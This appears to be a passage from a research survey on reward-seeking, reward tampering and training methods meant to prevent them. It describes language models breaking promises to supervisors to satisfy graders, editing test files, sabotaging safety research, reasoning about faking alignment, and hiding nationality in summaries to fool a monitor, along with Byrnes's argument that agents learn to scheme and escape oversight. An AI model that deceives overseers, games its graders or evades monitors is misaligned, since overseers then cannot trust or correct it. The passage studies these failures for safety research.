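A model scores 1 if it always follows the grader, −1 if it always follows the user, and about 0 if it ignores both. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues first convert the rates to log-odds, so that changes are still visible in behaviour that was already very common or very rare. They also tested two other choices of coding style, and set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law as well as users.

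To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had already leaned that way, and they think their training hadn't fully overcome this.

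They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. Their preferences among those three changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming tasks and smaller or uncertain on some others.

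A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't complete its task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

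| What the model believed about the grader | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards completing the task; leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty; leaders want the task completed | 24% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled the leaders' rule against lying, noted that its answers were usually graded on whether the tests passed, and described its plan as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" before breaking the promise. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as an example, so it doesn't indicate how common such reasoning is. The difference was also much larger for the late checkpoint than the early one on a task that gave it an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

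The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completion, but it had done so about as often before it read any documents, so learning this didn't make it less honest. The large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty, which lowered the rate to 9%. An engineer who saw only the 9% might think that the model had learned to value honesty.

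This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce something like a reward goal. A habit of exploiting tests wouldn't respond to documents about quotation marks. But the measurement doesn't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect another aim, and Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish the two. No one offered the models control of the reward signal without the grader's approval, either. The late checkpoint might refuse such an offer, or it might never have formed a long plan of any kind.

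The evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, and models that could repeat the invented facts when asked directly sometimes failed to use them in a task. A result of zero could therefore mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that it didn't absorb the documents properly.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) was the first attempt to replicate the experiment. It tested Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its training with automatically checked rewards, and did not find the effect. The result counts against the idea that all such training produces reward-seekers, and it fits the view that the amount and variety of training matter. But it can't settle which explanation is right without a check that the method would have detected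 any reward-seeking in Olmo.

### Models that cheat on tests

Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The training rewarded any program that passed its tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. When the models chose between two ways of writing lists in code, the grader's preference shifted the choice by 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, seems to have learned to satisfy graders in general, as well as to edit test files.

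But cheating alone doesn't show that a model seeks reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same group, gives the example of a model that always adds an instruction to skip difficult tests. It could do this without reasoning about reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker may behave well if it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

In Anthropic's late-2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model documents describing ways to exploit tests, then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's own training that were open to those exploits. One exploit was to end a program early so that the testing software recorded a success. When the model learned to cheat, other bad behaviour increased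 sharply. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in about half of its answers.

A goal of receiving reward doesn't explain the sabotage well, because nobody rewarded it. In the study, a habit of exploiting tests came with a broader change in the model's behaviour. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model cheated just as freely, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The rewards were the same in both cases, so what the model learned from them depended on how it interpreted its own actions. This supports Turner's view that a reward signal doesn't determine the goal an agent acquires. Such instructions are only a partial remedy, since Højmark and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which models trained with them could still generalise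 badly.

### Reasoning about graders

Much of the other evidence about what models think during training shows that they are aware of a grader, but doesn't establish that reward is their goal. In tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues examined reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy them in 39–42%. In one such task, a late checkpoint answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones.

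Here the model acted on its reasoning, but it doesn't always. A model can think about oversight and then follow other values, or act against what it believes the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues call reasoning about oversight from outside the given scenario "metagaming", and treat it as a separate property. A model may also act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

Researchers therefore also look inside the models. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This shows that the representation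 was helping the model to score well and wasn't merely correlated with its score. However, a model could use its knowledge of the grader to earn reward without planning for reward, much as a student can use knowledge of the examiner while caring mainly about the subject.

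## Feedback on plans before they are carried out

A designer can reward an agent for the results of its actions, or have someone judge a proposed action or a predicted future before the agent acts. When the reward depends on results, the agent's action can change its score by altering the camera, the scoring program or the overseer. Someone who judges in advance has already decided by the time the action takes effect. If the cleaning robot has to propose each plan to its owner, for example, the owner can reject a plan to hold a picture in front of the camera before the robot carries it out.

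The robot could still benefit from making a bad plan sound good. It also misses out on any good plan whose results the owner can't foresee. Suppose a bacterial cleaner would remove an old stain with half the usual effort. A robot that earned rewards for clean floors could try the cleaner and learn that it works. But an owner who hears only that the robot plans to pour bacteria on the floor may well say no.

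### Labels on imagined futures

ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation", asks people about futures that a world model has imagined. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, designed it for tasks where nobody can write down the reward function and the agent shouldn't have to discover dangers by running into them. It has three stages:

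1. The agent learns a world model from recorded behaviour. The first experiments used random movements, but safe demonstrations by people would also work.
2. A search uses the world model to create imagined trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels. This repeats until the user is satisfied with the predictions.
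3. A planner looks for the actions with the highest total predicted reward, and replans as it goes.

The finished agent is a current-function planner whose function people have examined before it acts. In the second stage, the search picks trajectories $\tau$ that maximise

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the probability that the world model gives to the trajectory, and $\lambda$ controls how realistic the trajectory has to be. $J$ measures how useful a label would be, and ReQueST uses four versions of it in turn. One favours trajectories on which the networks' predictions disagree, and another favours trajectories unlike those the user has already labelled. A third looks for the lowest predicted reward, to check that the networks identify danger correctly. The fourth looks for the highest predicted reward, which finds plans that the networks overrate. A planner would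 also find many of these plans, through the optimiser's curse, but here the user sees them in time to correct the networks.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on a simple navigation task. During training the agent started in the lower left of a square, near its goal, and in the test it started in the upper right, near a trap. Agents that could ask only about places they had visited rarely came across the trap in training and failed in 75% of tests. ReQueST could generate hypothetical positions anywhere in the square, so it asked about the trap, learned to recognise every unsafe state, and never entered one. A program stood in for the user. This task suited unrealistic questions, but in a car-racing game ReQueST did best when it kept to realistic trajectories.

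In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with real people. The agent had to eat three apples in a 3D arena, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. Twenty contractors, told to stay safe, spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and the world model learned from their recordings. Another 10 hours of work produced 700 judgements of imagined video clips. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve to show how good the situation was at each moment. The curves gave high values to being near an apple, so the best plan would have been to stand beside one for ever. The researchers therefore had to program a bonus for eating it.

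In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge. The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary learner that received the true rewards ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and all of those falls were contractors' mistakes during exploration.

In another version, an ordinary learner could tamper with its reward, which was set by the distance between two blocks on the floor. It pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high level, and hardly did the task. ReQueST's planner didn't receive its reward through the blocks, so it had no incentive to move them. But the contractors had also been told to draw low values near the blocks, so the test can't show whether the planner avoided tampering because it lacked an incentive or because of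 those low values.

The method requires people to recognise danger in a predicted video. Rahtz and colleagues expect this to hold for present tasks but warn that future systems might tamper in ways that nobody recognises. The method also works better when danger develops gradually, because contractors can mark the intermediate states as warnings. When a robot holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor, there are almost no such states between safety and a broken cup.

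### Approval instead of reward

In 2014 Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the SmartVault example, proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes whichever action its overseer would approve of most. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, write $\delta(s,k)$ for the overseer's approval of action $k$ in state $s$, so the agent chooses

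$$a = \arg\max_k \delta(s,k).$$

The agent considers only the overseer's next judgement, so the overseer has to consider the later consequences. Suppose the cleaning robot has to fetch a bucket before it can mop. Fetching the bucket doesn't clean anything, so a robot that considered only its next reward for clean floors would never do it. But an overseer who knows what the bucket is for will approve of fetching it. Approval therefore serves as a value function, but it comes from a person's foresight rather than from past rewards.

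An approval-directed agent has one less motive to tamper. A received-reward planner might spend twenty steps getting to the computer that scores it, because it counts the rewards that would follow. An approval-directed agent doesn't count later scores, so it has no reason to set out. But if it is already next to the computer and one push would raise the score for that push, it has a reason to push.

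The overseer could prevent this by scoring every proposal before the agent acts. But the agent would then have to wait for a person at each step, and Uesato and colleagues consider that impractical. Their alternative, decoupled approval, draws two actions from the same policy, takes one of them and asks about the other:

1. Observe the state $s$.
2. Draw an action $a$ to take and, independently, an action $k$ to ask about.
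3. Take $a$, which leads to a new state.
4. Receive the approval of $k$, written $\tilde d$, which tampering may have distorted.
5. Update the policy as if the agent had taken $k$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(k \mid s).$$

This is the REINFORCE update from the previous section, except that the judged action replaces the action taken. To see the difference, suppose a robot is equally likely to mop or to push the device that records approval. The overseer gives mopping a score of 1 and pushing a score of 0, but each push adds 10 to the next score.

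| What the overseer judges | Average score for mopping | Average score for pushing |
|---|---|---|
| The action the robot takes | 1 | 10 |
| An action drawn separately | 6 | 5 |

In the second row, the robot pushes the device half the time whichever action the question is about. Both averages therefore rise by 5, and mopping keeps its lead of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as it would be without tampering. If $c$ is the amount that tampering adds, then

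$$\mathbb{E}[c\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = 0.$$

The first step holds because the robot draws $k$ independently of the action that causes $c$. The second holds because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so giving every action the same bonus can't make them all more likely.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score for every action the robot might ask about. Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise only their own scores. Suppose the robot can give a speech that briefly convinces its owner that speeches are worth 10, while the owner still values mopping at 1. If the robot gives the speech half the time, questions about speeches score 5 on average, and training favours speeches. If it gives the speech one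 time in twenty, they score 0.5, and training still favours mopping. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can tolerate such actions if they are rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work.

They tested the method in a 3D world where, as in the later ReQueST experiment, the distance between two blocks encodes the feedback. The agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then opens a door to reach a large one worth 10. These are the results for agents that adjust their policies directly and for three comparison agents, two that use ordinary reward and one whose reward didn't pass through the blocks.

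| Agent's feedback | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an action drawn separately | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks and presumably bumped into them by accident. The agent in the third row collected apples until it came near a block, threw the block, and went back to collecting apples. Ignoring later scores had stopped it from seeking out chances to tamper, and decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. A Q-learning version showed the same pattern, tampering in 26% of episodes with approval of the action taken and in 12% with decoupling.

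The detector in the second row had caught all the tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that trained against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

The approval in this experiment came from a value network trained on the true rewards, not from a person. The agents that received it therefore had feedback based on very accurate predictions of future reward, which the two agents that received reward through the blocks lacked. A human judge would also have to assess some actions that the agent never takes, without ever seeing their results.

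### MONA

Google DeepMind's MONA, or "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", combines approval with an ordinary reward for each step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*MONA*, 2025) designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two coordinated steps. For example, an agent might write an easy test and then pass it.

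Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards expected later. MONA replaces the later rewards with a judgement, so the agent learns to choose the action $a$ in state $s_i$ that maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. To apply the method, engineers cut each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval $r^A$ to each step's immediate reward, and train as usual.

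Farquhar and colleagues analyse the agent's motives with the same kind of influence diagram that Everitt and colleagues used. In ordinary training, chains of arrows lead from an action through every later state to later rewards, so the agent has a motive to control all of them. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the action's score, so the agent has a motive to influence only the present state, reward and approval. Influencing approval includes misleading the overseer about where the action will lead.

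### Easy tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

In the coding experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training.

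The test-writing reward counted for a tenth as much as the reward for passing. Suppose a varied set of tests would lead to a pass rate of 70%, and ten copies of one trivial test would lead to 100%. Both sets earn the full test-writing reward. Ordinary training gives the varied tests 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and the copies 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, so it favours the copies. MONA gives each set 0.1, so it favours neither.

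After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were mostly writing the same trivial test ten times. One of them, asked for a program that sorts a list, tested it only on 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA agents earned less training reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Nothing in MONA's reward encouraged thorough testing, so the variety in the MONA agents' tests probably came from habits the model already had.

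In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application, and a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the application based on its summary alone. It received a reward of +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. The researchers invented the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A model that did not use nationality could therefore get an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

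The MONA agents scored about that much. The ordinary agents had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, so they scored more even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. For example, one applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary presented these figures as a good sign when the application described her as Welsh, but warned that she had very little money left over when it described her as English. Changing only the nationality in the applications made the ordinary agents' decisions much less accurate but left the MONA agents' accuracy about the same.

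In the camera experiment, an agent on a 4 × 4 board pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. The designers want one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. But the agent can push one box in front of the camera to block its view, then put both boxes in the hole. If the intended solution takes 5 steps, it earns 0.95, while a 15-step solution that blocks the camera earns 1.85.

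Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but the one-step MONA agent didn't. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the trick about as fast as a new agent learned the task, so MONA does more than keep agents from discovering it. They calculated approval in this experiment from how well the intended solution would do from each position, so the overseer was again close to perfect.

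A further test was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected two bidding agents to learn to collude under ordinary training, but the agents learned to bid competitively under both methods.

### When the overseer can't see far enough

Approval can replace the removed rewards only if it is informative. When the researchers added random noise to the approval in the camera experiment, the one-step agent failed at the task more often. Letting the agent plan a few steps ahead restored its performance. With some planning lengths the agent still avoided the trick, but with longer ones it used the trick again.

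MONA can go beyond what an expert would do. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval of an action equals the total reward the expert would earn after it. If the approval equals what the best possible policy would earn, MONA finds the best policy. MONA performs worse when the overseer doesn't understand a good plan. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played "Move 37", which top players first took for a blunder. An overseer would have given the move a low score, and an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it.

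The coding and loan experiments don't measure this loss, because their higher rewards came from cheating. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. In most other tasks, a strange plan with a high reward could be brilliant or could exploit a mistake, and an overseer may not be able to tell which.

An overseer could try to recover some of the lost plans by using more information about results. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, which the table lists roughly from safest to least safe.

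| How the overseer reaches a verdict | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Rejects plans they couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Rejects plans whose value they can't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The market may expect a high reward without revealing that it will come from cheating |
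| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward they get | The agent can nudge them into completing its trick |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | The agent can learn any trick that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in reality | Everything that can go wrong in ordinary reinforcement learning |

One experiment on the loan task used something like the fourth method, with a frozen model making the decision in place of a person. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to the tone. MONA's protection disappeared, although the agent still optimised only one step at a time.

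MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. In the coding task, the agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because they thought detecting and correcting bad behaviour would be enough for those systems. An agent might also acquire its own goals in training and use a trick that takes many steps to achieve them, even if training never rewarded that trick.

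### An agent that aims at the verdict

Alex Turner objects to any design in which the agent's goal is to find plans that a grader rates highly. This objection concerns which goal designers should try to give an agent, so it is separate from Turner's claim that training on reward needn't make reward the agent's goal.

Suppose the designers want diamonds, so they build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and an agent whose goal is to find the plan with the highest estimate. The agent would then favour a plan that makes the grader wildly overestimate. It can do this without tampering with the grader or interacting with it. For example, if its goal were to find the plan that Albert Einstein would have rated highest after long thought, it would look for plans that would have fooled him. The optimiser's curse leads an ordinary planner to pick overrated plans by accident,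 but this agent has a reason to look for them.

Turner compares two imaginary children. One wants to do whatever their mother would judge to be hard work, and the other wants to work hard. The first child would be as satisfied with a plan that deceived the mother as with one that involved real hard work. The second child may also rate a few plans and pick the best, but only as a means of choosing how to work. For instance, this child might walk away from friends discussing a video game because the conversation would be distracting in the next lesson.

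Turner estimates about a 95% chance that designers will fail to train a grader secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about a 90% chance even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent than the agent. The argument depends heavily on these personal estimates, since an agent can't exploit mistakes it can't find.

Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, replied that instilling values directly has a similar problem. The mother has to instil the value somehow, and if she does it by praising the child for taking on difficult work, the child may come to value difficulty itself, enrol in harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse grades. Likewise, if trainers mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the plan that produced it, the agent may come to value pictures. A capable agent would then pursue pictures as effectively as the other agent looks for flaws in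 its grader.

Shah also argues that a grader only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its mistakes. It could examine both a plan and the reasoning behind it, and reject any plan that would make the agent more intelligent without also improving the grader. If people don't yet know whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires, the grader could leave the question open and favour plans that help them decide.

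Turner answers that values tolerate small errors better than graders do. Someone who loves pink diamonds and someone who loves white ones will both make diamonds, but one plan that the grader badly overrates is enough to ruin a search over all plans. This is persuasive for small errors, but Shah's example of an agent that values pictures involves a large one. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about which errors training is more likely to produce.

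Another participant in the discussion pointed out that it matters what the agent does with the grader. Suppose a grader has two parts, one that predicts a plan's outcome and one that scores outcomes. The first part wrongly predicts 1,000 diamonds from plan A, which would produce none, and correctly predicts 50 from plan B. An agent that wants the highest rating from the grader picks A, and sticks with A even if it discovers the mistake, because the grader still rates A highest. An agent that wants the actual outcome to score well might also pick A at first, but discovering the mistake gives it a reason to correct the predictor and switch to B.

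The second agent no longer aims to have its plans rated highly. In Demski's terms, it uses the grader rather than merely mentioning it. But splitting the grader protects only against prediction errors. If the part that scores outcomes scores glass as if it were diamond, the agent will make glass and see no mistake to correct.

### Which designs the objection reaches

The objection applies most directly to approval-directed agents, which by definition aim at an overseer's verdict. How serious it is depends on what they can propose. An agent that proposes actions in three paragraphs of English has far more ways to fool an overseer than one that can only move left or right. The agents in the decoupled-approval experiments could only move around and handle objects, so those experiments hardly test the objection. Decoupling also wouldn't answer the objection, because it stops the action taken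 from distorting a verdict but doesn't correct the overseer's own mistakes.

Turner's objection does not cover rewards that people give during training. MONA is a training method, so the objection applies to it only if the trained agent comes to aim at approval. Experiments by Højmark and colleagues suggest that language models can learn to aim at what a grader rewards. A MONA agent that did so would have no reason to set up a deception over many steps, but it would have reason to make each proposal as persuasive as possible. Farquhar and colleagues accept that letting the agent explain its proposals could make this worse.

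ReQueST's planner scores predicted futures with a function learned from labels that people gave before the planning began, so it isn't optimising for anyone's verdict on its plans. It can still pick plans that the function overrates. In the apple experiment, the planner compared only 128 random trajectories each time it planned, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the function would be on plans found by a much more extensive search.

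## Reward functions that read the agent's beliefs and plans

An overseer who judges a plan in advance sees what the agent proposes but not why. A reward function could also take its input from inside the agent, and reward the same words differently depending on whether the agent believes them. Byrnes calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. The name comes from the school of psychology that studied behaviour and refused to discuss thoughts. A non-behaviourist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. Hibbard's utility function also took the agent's beliefs as input, but used them as information about the world rather than about the agent.

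Almost every reward function in the literature is behaviourist. A game score depends on what happens in the game, and the reward model in RLHF scores the text a language model has written. The best-known exception is a curiosity reward, which rewards an agent for seeing things it failed to predict, so two agents that see the same thing can receive different rewards. Byrnes thinks curiosity makes an agent harder to align, so making a reward depend on an agent's thoughts isn't enough to align it.

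### Lying and getting caught

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that behaviourist rewards will eventually produce agents that scheme. A scheming agent pretends to cooperate while looking for opportunities to escape control or do serious harm, and counts as scheming even if none comes. The argument is mainly about future actor-critic agents that learn as Byrnes thinks the brain does. Byrnes extends it to language models only if they come to gain most of their ability from reinforcement learning and little from imitating human text.

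A designer can punish only the lies that somebody detects. Suppose the cleaning robot reports every evening whether it has mopped. If it hasn't, it gets 0 for admitting it, 2 for a false report that the owner believes, and −10 for a false report that the owner doesn't believe.

| Report | Chance that the owner detects a lie | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | – | 0 |
| Crude lie | 90% | −8.8 |
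| Careful lie | 5% | 1.4 |

The punishments fit two rules equally well, "don't lie" and "don't get caught lying". The rewards for careful lies fit only the second, so Byrnes expects the agent to become motivated by that rule and then extend it to larger matters. Such an agent would want to send a copy of itself onto the internet to gather money and computing power if it could do so safely. The copy could help with almost any goal that training might have produced, from winning video games to writing a great scientific paper. Byrnes admits that this shows only that the strategy would raise reward, and that training often fails to find such strategies.

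### Objections and replies

Designers could set traps, called honeypots, in which the agent seems able to misbehave unseen, and punish it when it tries. Byrnes recommends traps as a check but doubts that they would change what the agent wants. A prisoner who is harshly punished for trying to escape still wants to leave, and he will go if a riot later leaves the gate open. The punishments teach him which escapes fail, and an agent would likewise learn to recognise traps.

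Another objection is that "don't lie" is the simpler rule, so a learning system should prefer it. Byrnes replies that learning systems pick up rules with exceptions when the exceptions predict reward, such as the rule in Pac-Man that touching a ghost is bad unless it has turned blue. The honest rule may not be simpler, since an agent that tries not to mislead people also has to keep track of what they believe.

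A more practical objection is that companies routinely train models with RLHF and don't get models that want to launch coups. Byrnes answers that RLHF adds little ability, makes only limited changes to the model, and mostly rewards short pieces of work. Byrnes is less reassured by training with automatically checked rewards, because models trained this way have often lied and cheated, and more of this training could wear away the good behaviour they learned from human text.

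In the comments, Rohin Shah objected that rewards cover only a limited period, currently a short one, so training should favour seeking power only if it pays off within that period. Byrnes replied that a capable planner can look much further ahead than its training did, and gave the example of a ten-year-old with a 30-year career plan. Shah also objected that monitors, like graders, don't have to be perfect, and that Byrnes seemed to assume that hostile AI systems would be flawless while helpful ones would have weaknesses.

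In response, Byrnes withdrew part of the argument and accepted that AI assistants might stop an agent from drifting too far towards serious scheming. But Byrnes maintained that imperfect monitoring would still produce an agent that wanted to escape. Similarly, a child who enjoys climbing a play structure may come to want to go to space, and parents can hardly prevent that wish even though they can easily prevent the trip.

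The robot example supports Shah up to a point. If the owner detected more than one careful lie in six, honesty would earn more on average. But this average matters only if the robot can't tell which evenings the owner is likely to check. If it knows that the owner never checks on Tuesdays, a lie on Tuesday earns 2 every time. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well agents will recognise gaps in their supervision, so "doomed" is too strong a word for Byrnes's argument.

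### Looking away from a spider

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) uses a spider to illustrate a problem that rewards on thoughts have to solve. A brain can have a built-in detector for a large spider in view but no built-in detector for one behind a cupboard, and the animal should avoid both.

Suppose that seeing the spider gives a reward of −10, and the animal then closes its eyes. At first its value function also gives −10 to "there is a spider nearby that I can't see", because the two situations are similar. Byrnes calls this generalisation downstream of the reward signal. It doesn't last, because the detector registers nothing while the animal's eyes are closed, and each resulting reward of 0 corrects the estimate. If each such experience moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 0, it will be about −3.5 after ten experiences and −1.2 after twenty, so the animal learns that closing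 its eyes solves the problem.

The remedy is to generalise upstream, before the brain computes the reward. A second learned component, the predictor, takes the animal's current thoughts $x$ and estimates whether the detector would respond. Let $d$ be 1 if the detector responds and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p(x)$ be the prediction. A simplified version of the rule is

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} -10\,d & \text{while the animal is looking} \\ -10\,p(x) & \text{while it is not,} \end{cases}$$

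$$p(x) \leftarrow p(x) + \alpha\,[d - p(x)] \quad \text{only while it is looking.}$$

If the thought of a hidden spider gives $p(x) = 0.8$, the reward is −8 every time the animal has that thought, with its eyes open or closed, so the value function settles at −8. To feel better, the animal has to move away or otherwise make itself believe that the spider has gone.

The restriction in the second line is necessary. Without it, the predictor would keep learning while the animal looked away and would receive $d = 0$ every time. Its prediction would fall to 0, and the animal would again learn to close its eyes.

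Byrnes thinks human compassion works in a similar way. People learn to recognise suffering in those around them, and then feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers a person a cup of bubble tea in return for destroying a planet of peaceful aliens, and nobody would ever know. Most people would refuse, since the thought of destroying the aliens is itself unpleasant. An AI with a behaviourist reward would have nothing comparable to make undetected harm unpleasant.

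A commenter suspected that at least 1–5% of people would keep accepting, and that fear of punishment explains more of people's good behaviour than Byrnes allows. Byrnes agreed, saying that human kindness shows that such motivation is possible, but not how common it is.

A reward that depends on the agent's beliefs also gives it a reason to avoid unpleasant thoughts. *Social drives 1* describes people who turn their attention away from someone's suffering, decide that the person is an enemy or doesn't matter, or persuade themselves that the person is fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever attend to a suffering friend, and suggests that they do so because they want others to admire their compassion and because anxiety holds their attention.

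### Which parts are claims about the brain

The two-line rule could work in a machine whether or not any brain uses it. Byrnes's claims about the brain are in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), with different levels of confidence:

- Byrnes is very confident that the brainstem and hypothalamus contain built-in detectors for things like spiders and other people, and that learned predictors, mainly in the striatum and amygdala, can set off the same reactions.
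- Byrnes feels "pretty good" about the idea that the brain directs attention and turns learning rates down to zero, so that predictors learn only at suitable moments.
- The specific circuit that would produce compassion and spite is speculative and, by Byrnes's own account, oversimplified at best.

The circuit needs a signal for "I am thinking of another person", but Byrnes can only guess which cells carry it. The May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still presents the whole account as a sketch.

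One critic doubted that learning could be so selective. If a spider lands on an old exercise bike in a basement, the predictor should learn to associate exercise bikes with fear, which doesn't seem to happen. Byrnes agreed that the predictor would learn something, but thought that after one event the bike, the basement and the lighting would each be only weak evidence of danger. The same bike in the same basement might make someone uneasy, but a bike in a gym wouldn't. Spiders on five bikes in five places would produce a noticeable fear of bikes.

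Others think compassion needs no special mechanism. *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) quotes the view that an agent's world model will represent "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in much the same way, so a learned reward model may give both a low value. Byrnes replies that this resemblance depends on the reward. A selfish agent isn't punished when somebody else is in pain, so its value function would learn to distinguish the two, as it did with the hidden spider.

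Even if Byrnes is right about the brain, a copy of human social instincts might not make an AI safe. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses three ways this could fail. The AI might care about the wrong beings. Honesty and helpfulness among people might depend on their having roughly equal power, which people and a far more capable AI would not have. And the AI's goals for the distant future might eventually displace its wish to behave well in the present.

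### Too much and too little updating

The spider rule works because it stops one part of the agent from learning at the wrong times. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* is about the more general question of when an agent's desires should stop changing. Byrnes distinguishes learning that changes beliefs, such as hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, from learning that changes desires, such as trying a new activity and loving it. A capable agent has to keep updating its beliefs, but designers could pause changes to its desires, which in these agents means pausing updates to the value function.

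If the updates continue, the value function fits the reward function better and better, including its flaws. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, the agent may come to like the idea of forcing people to give good feedback. (The exception, as before, is a plan that prevents its own correction.)

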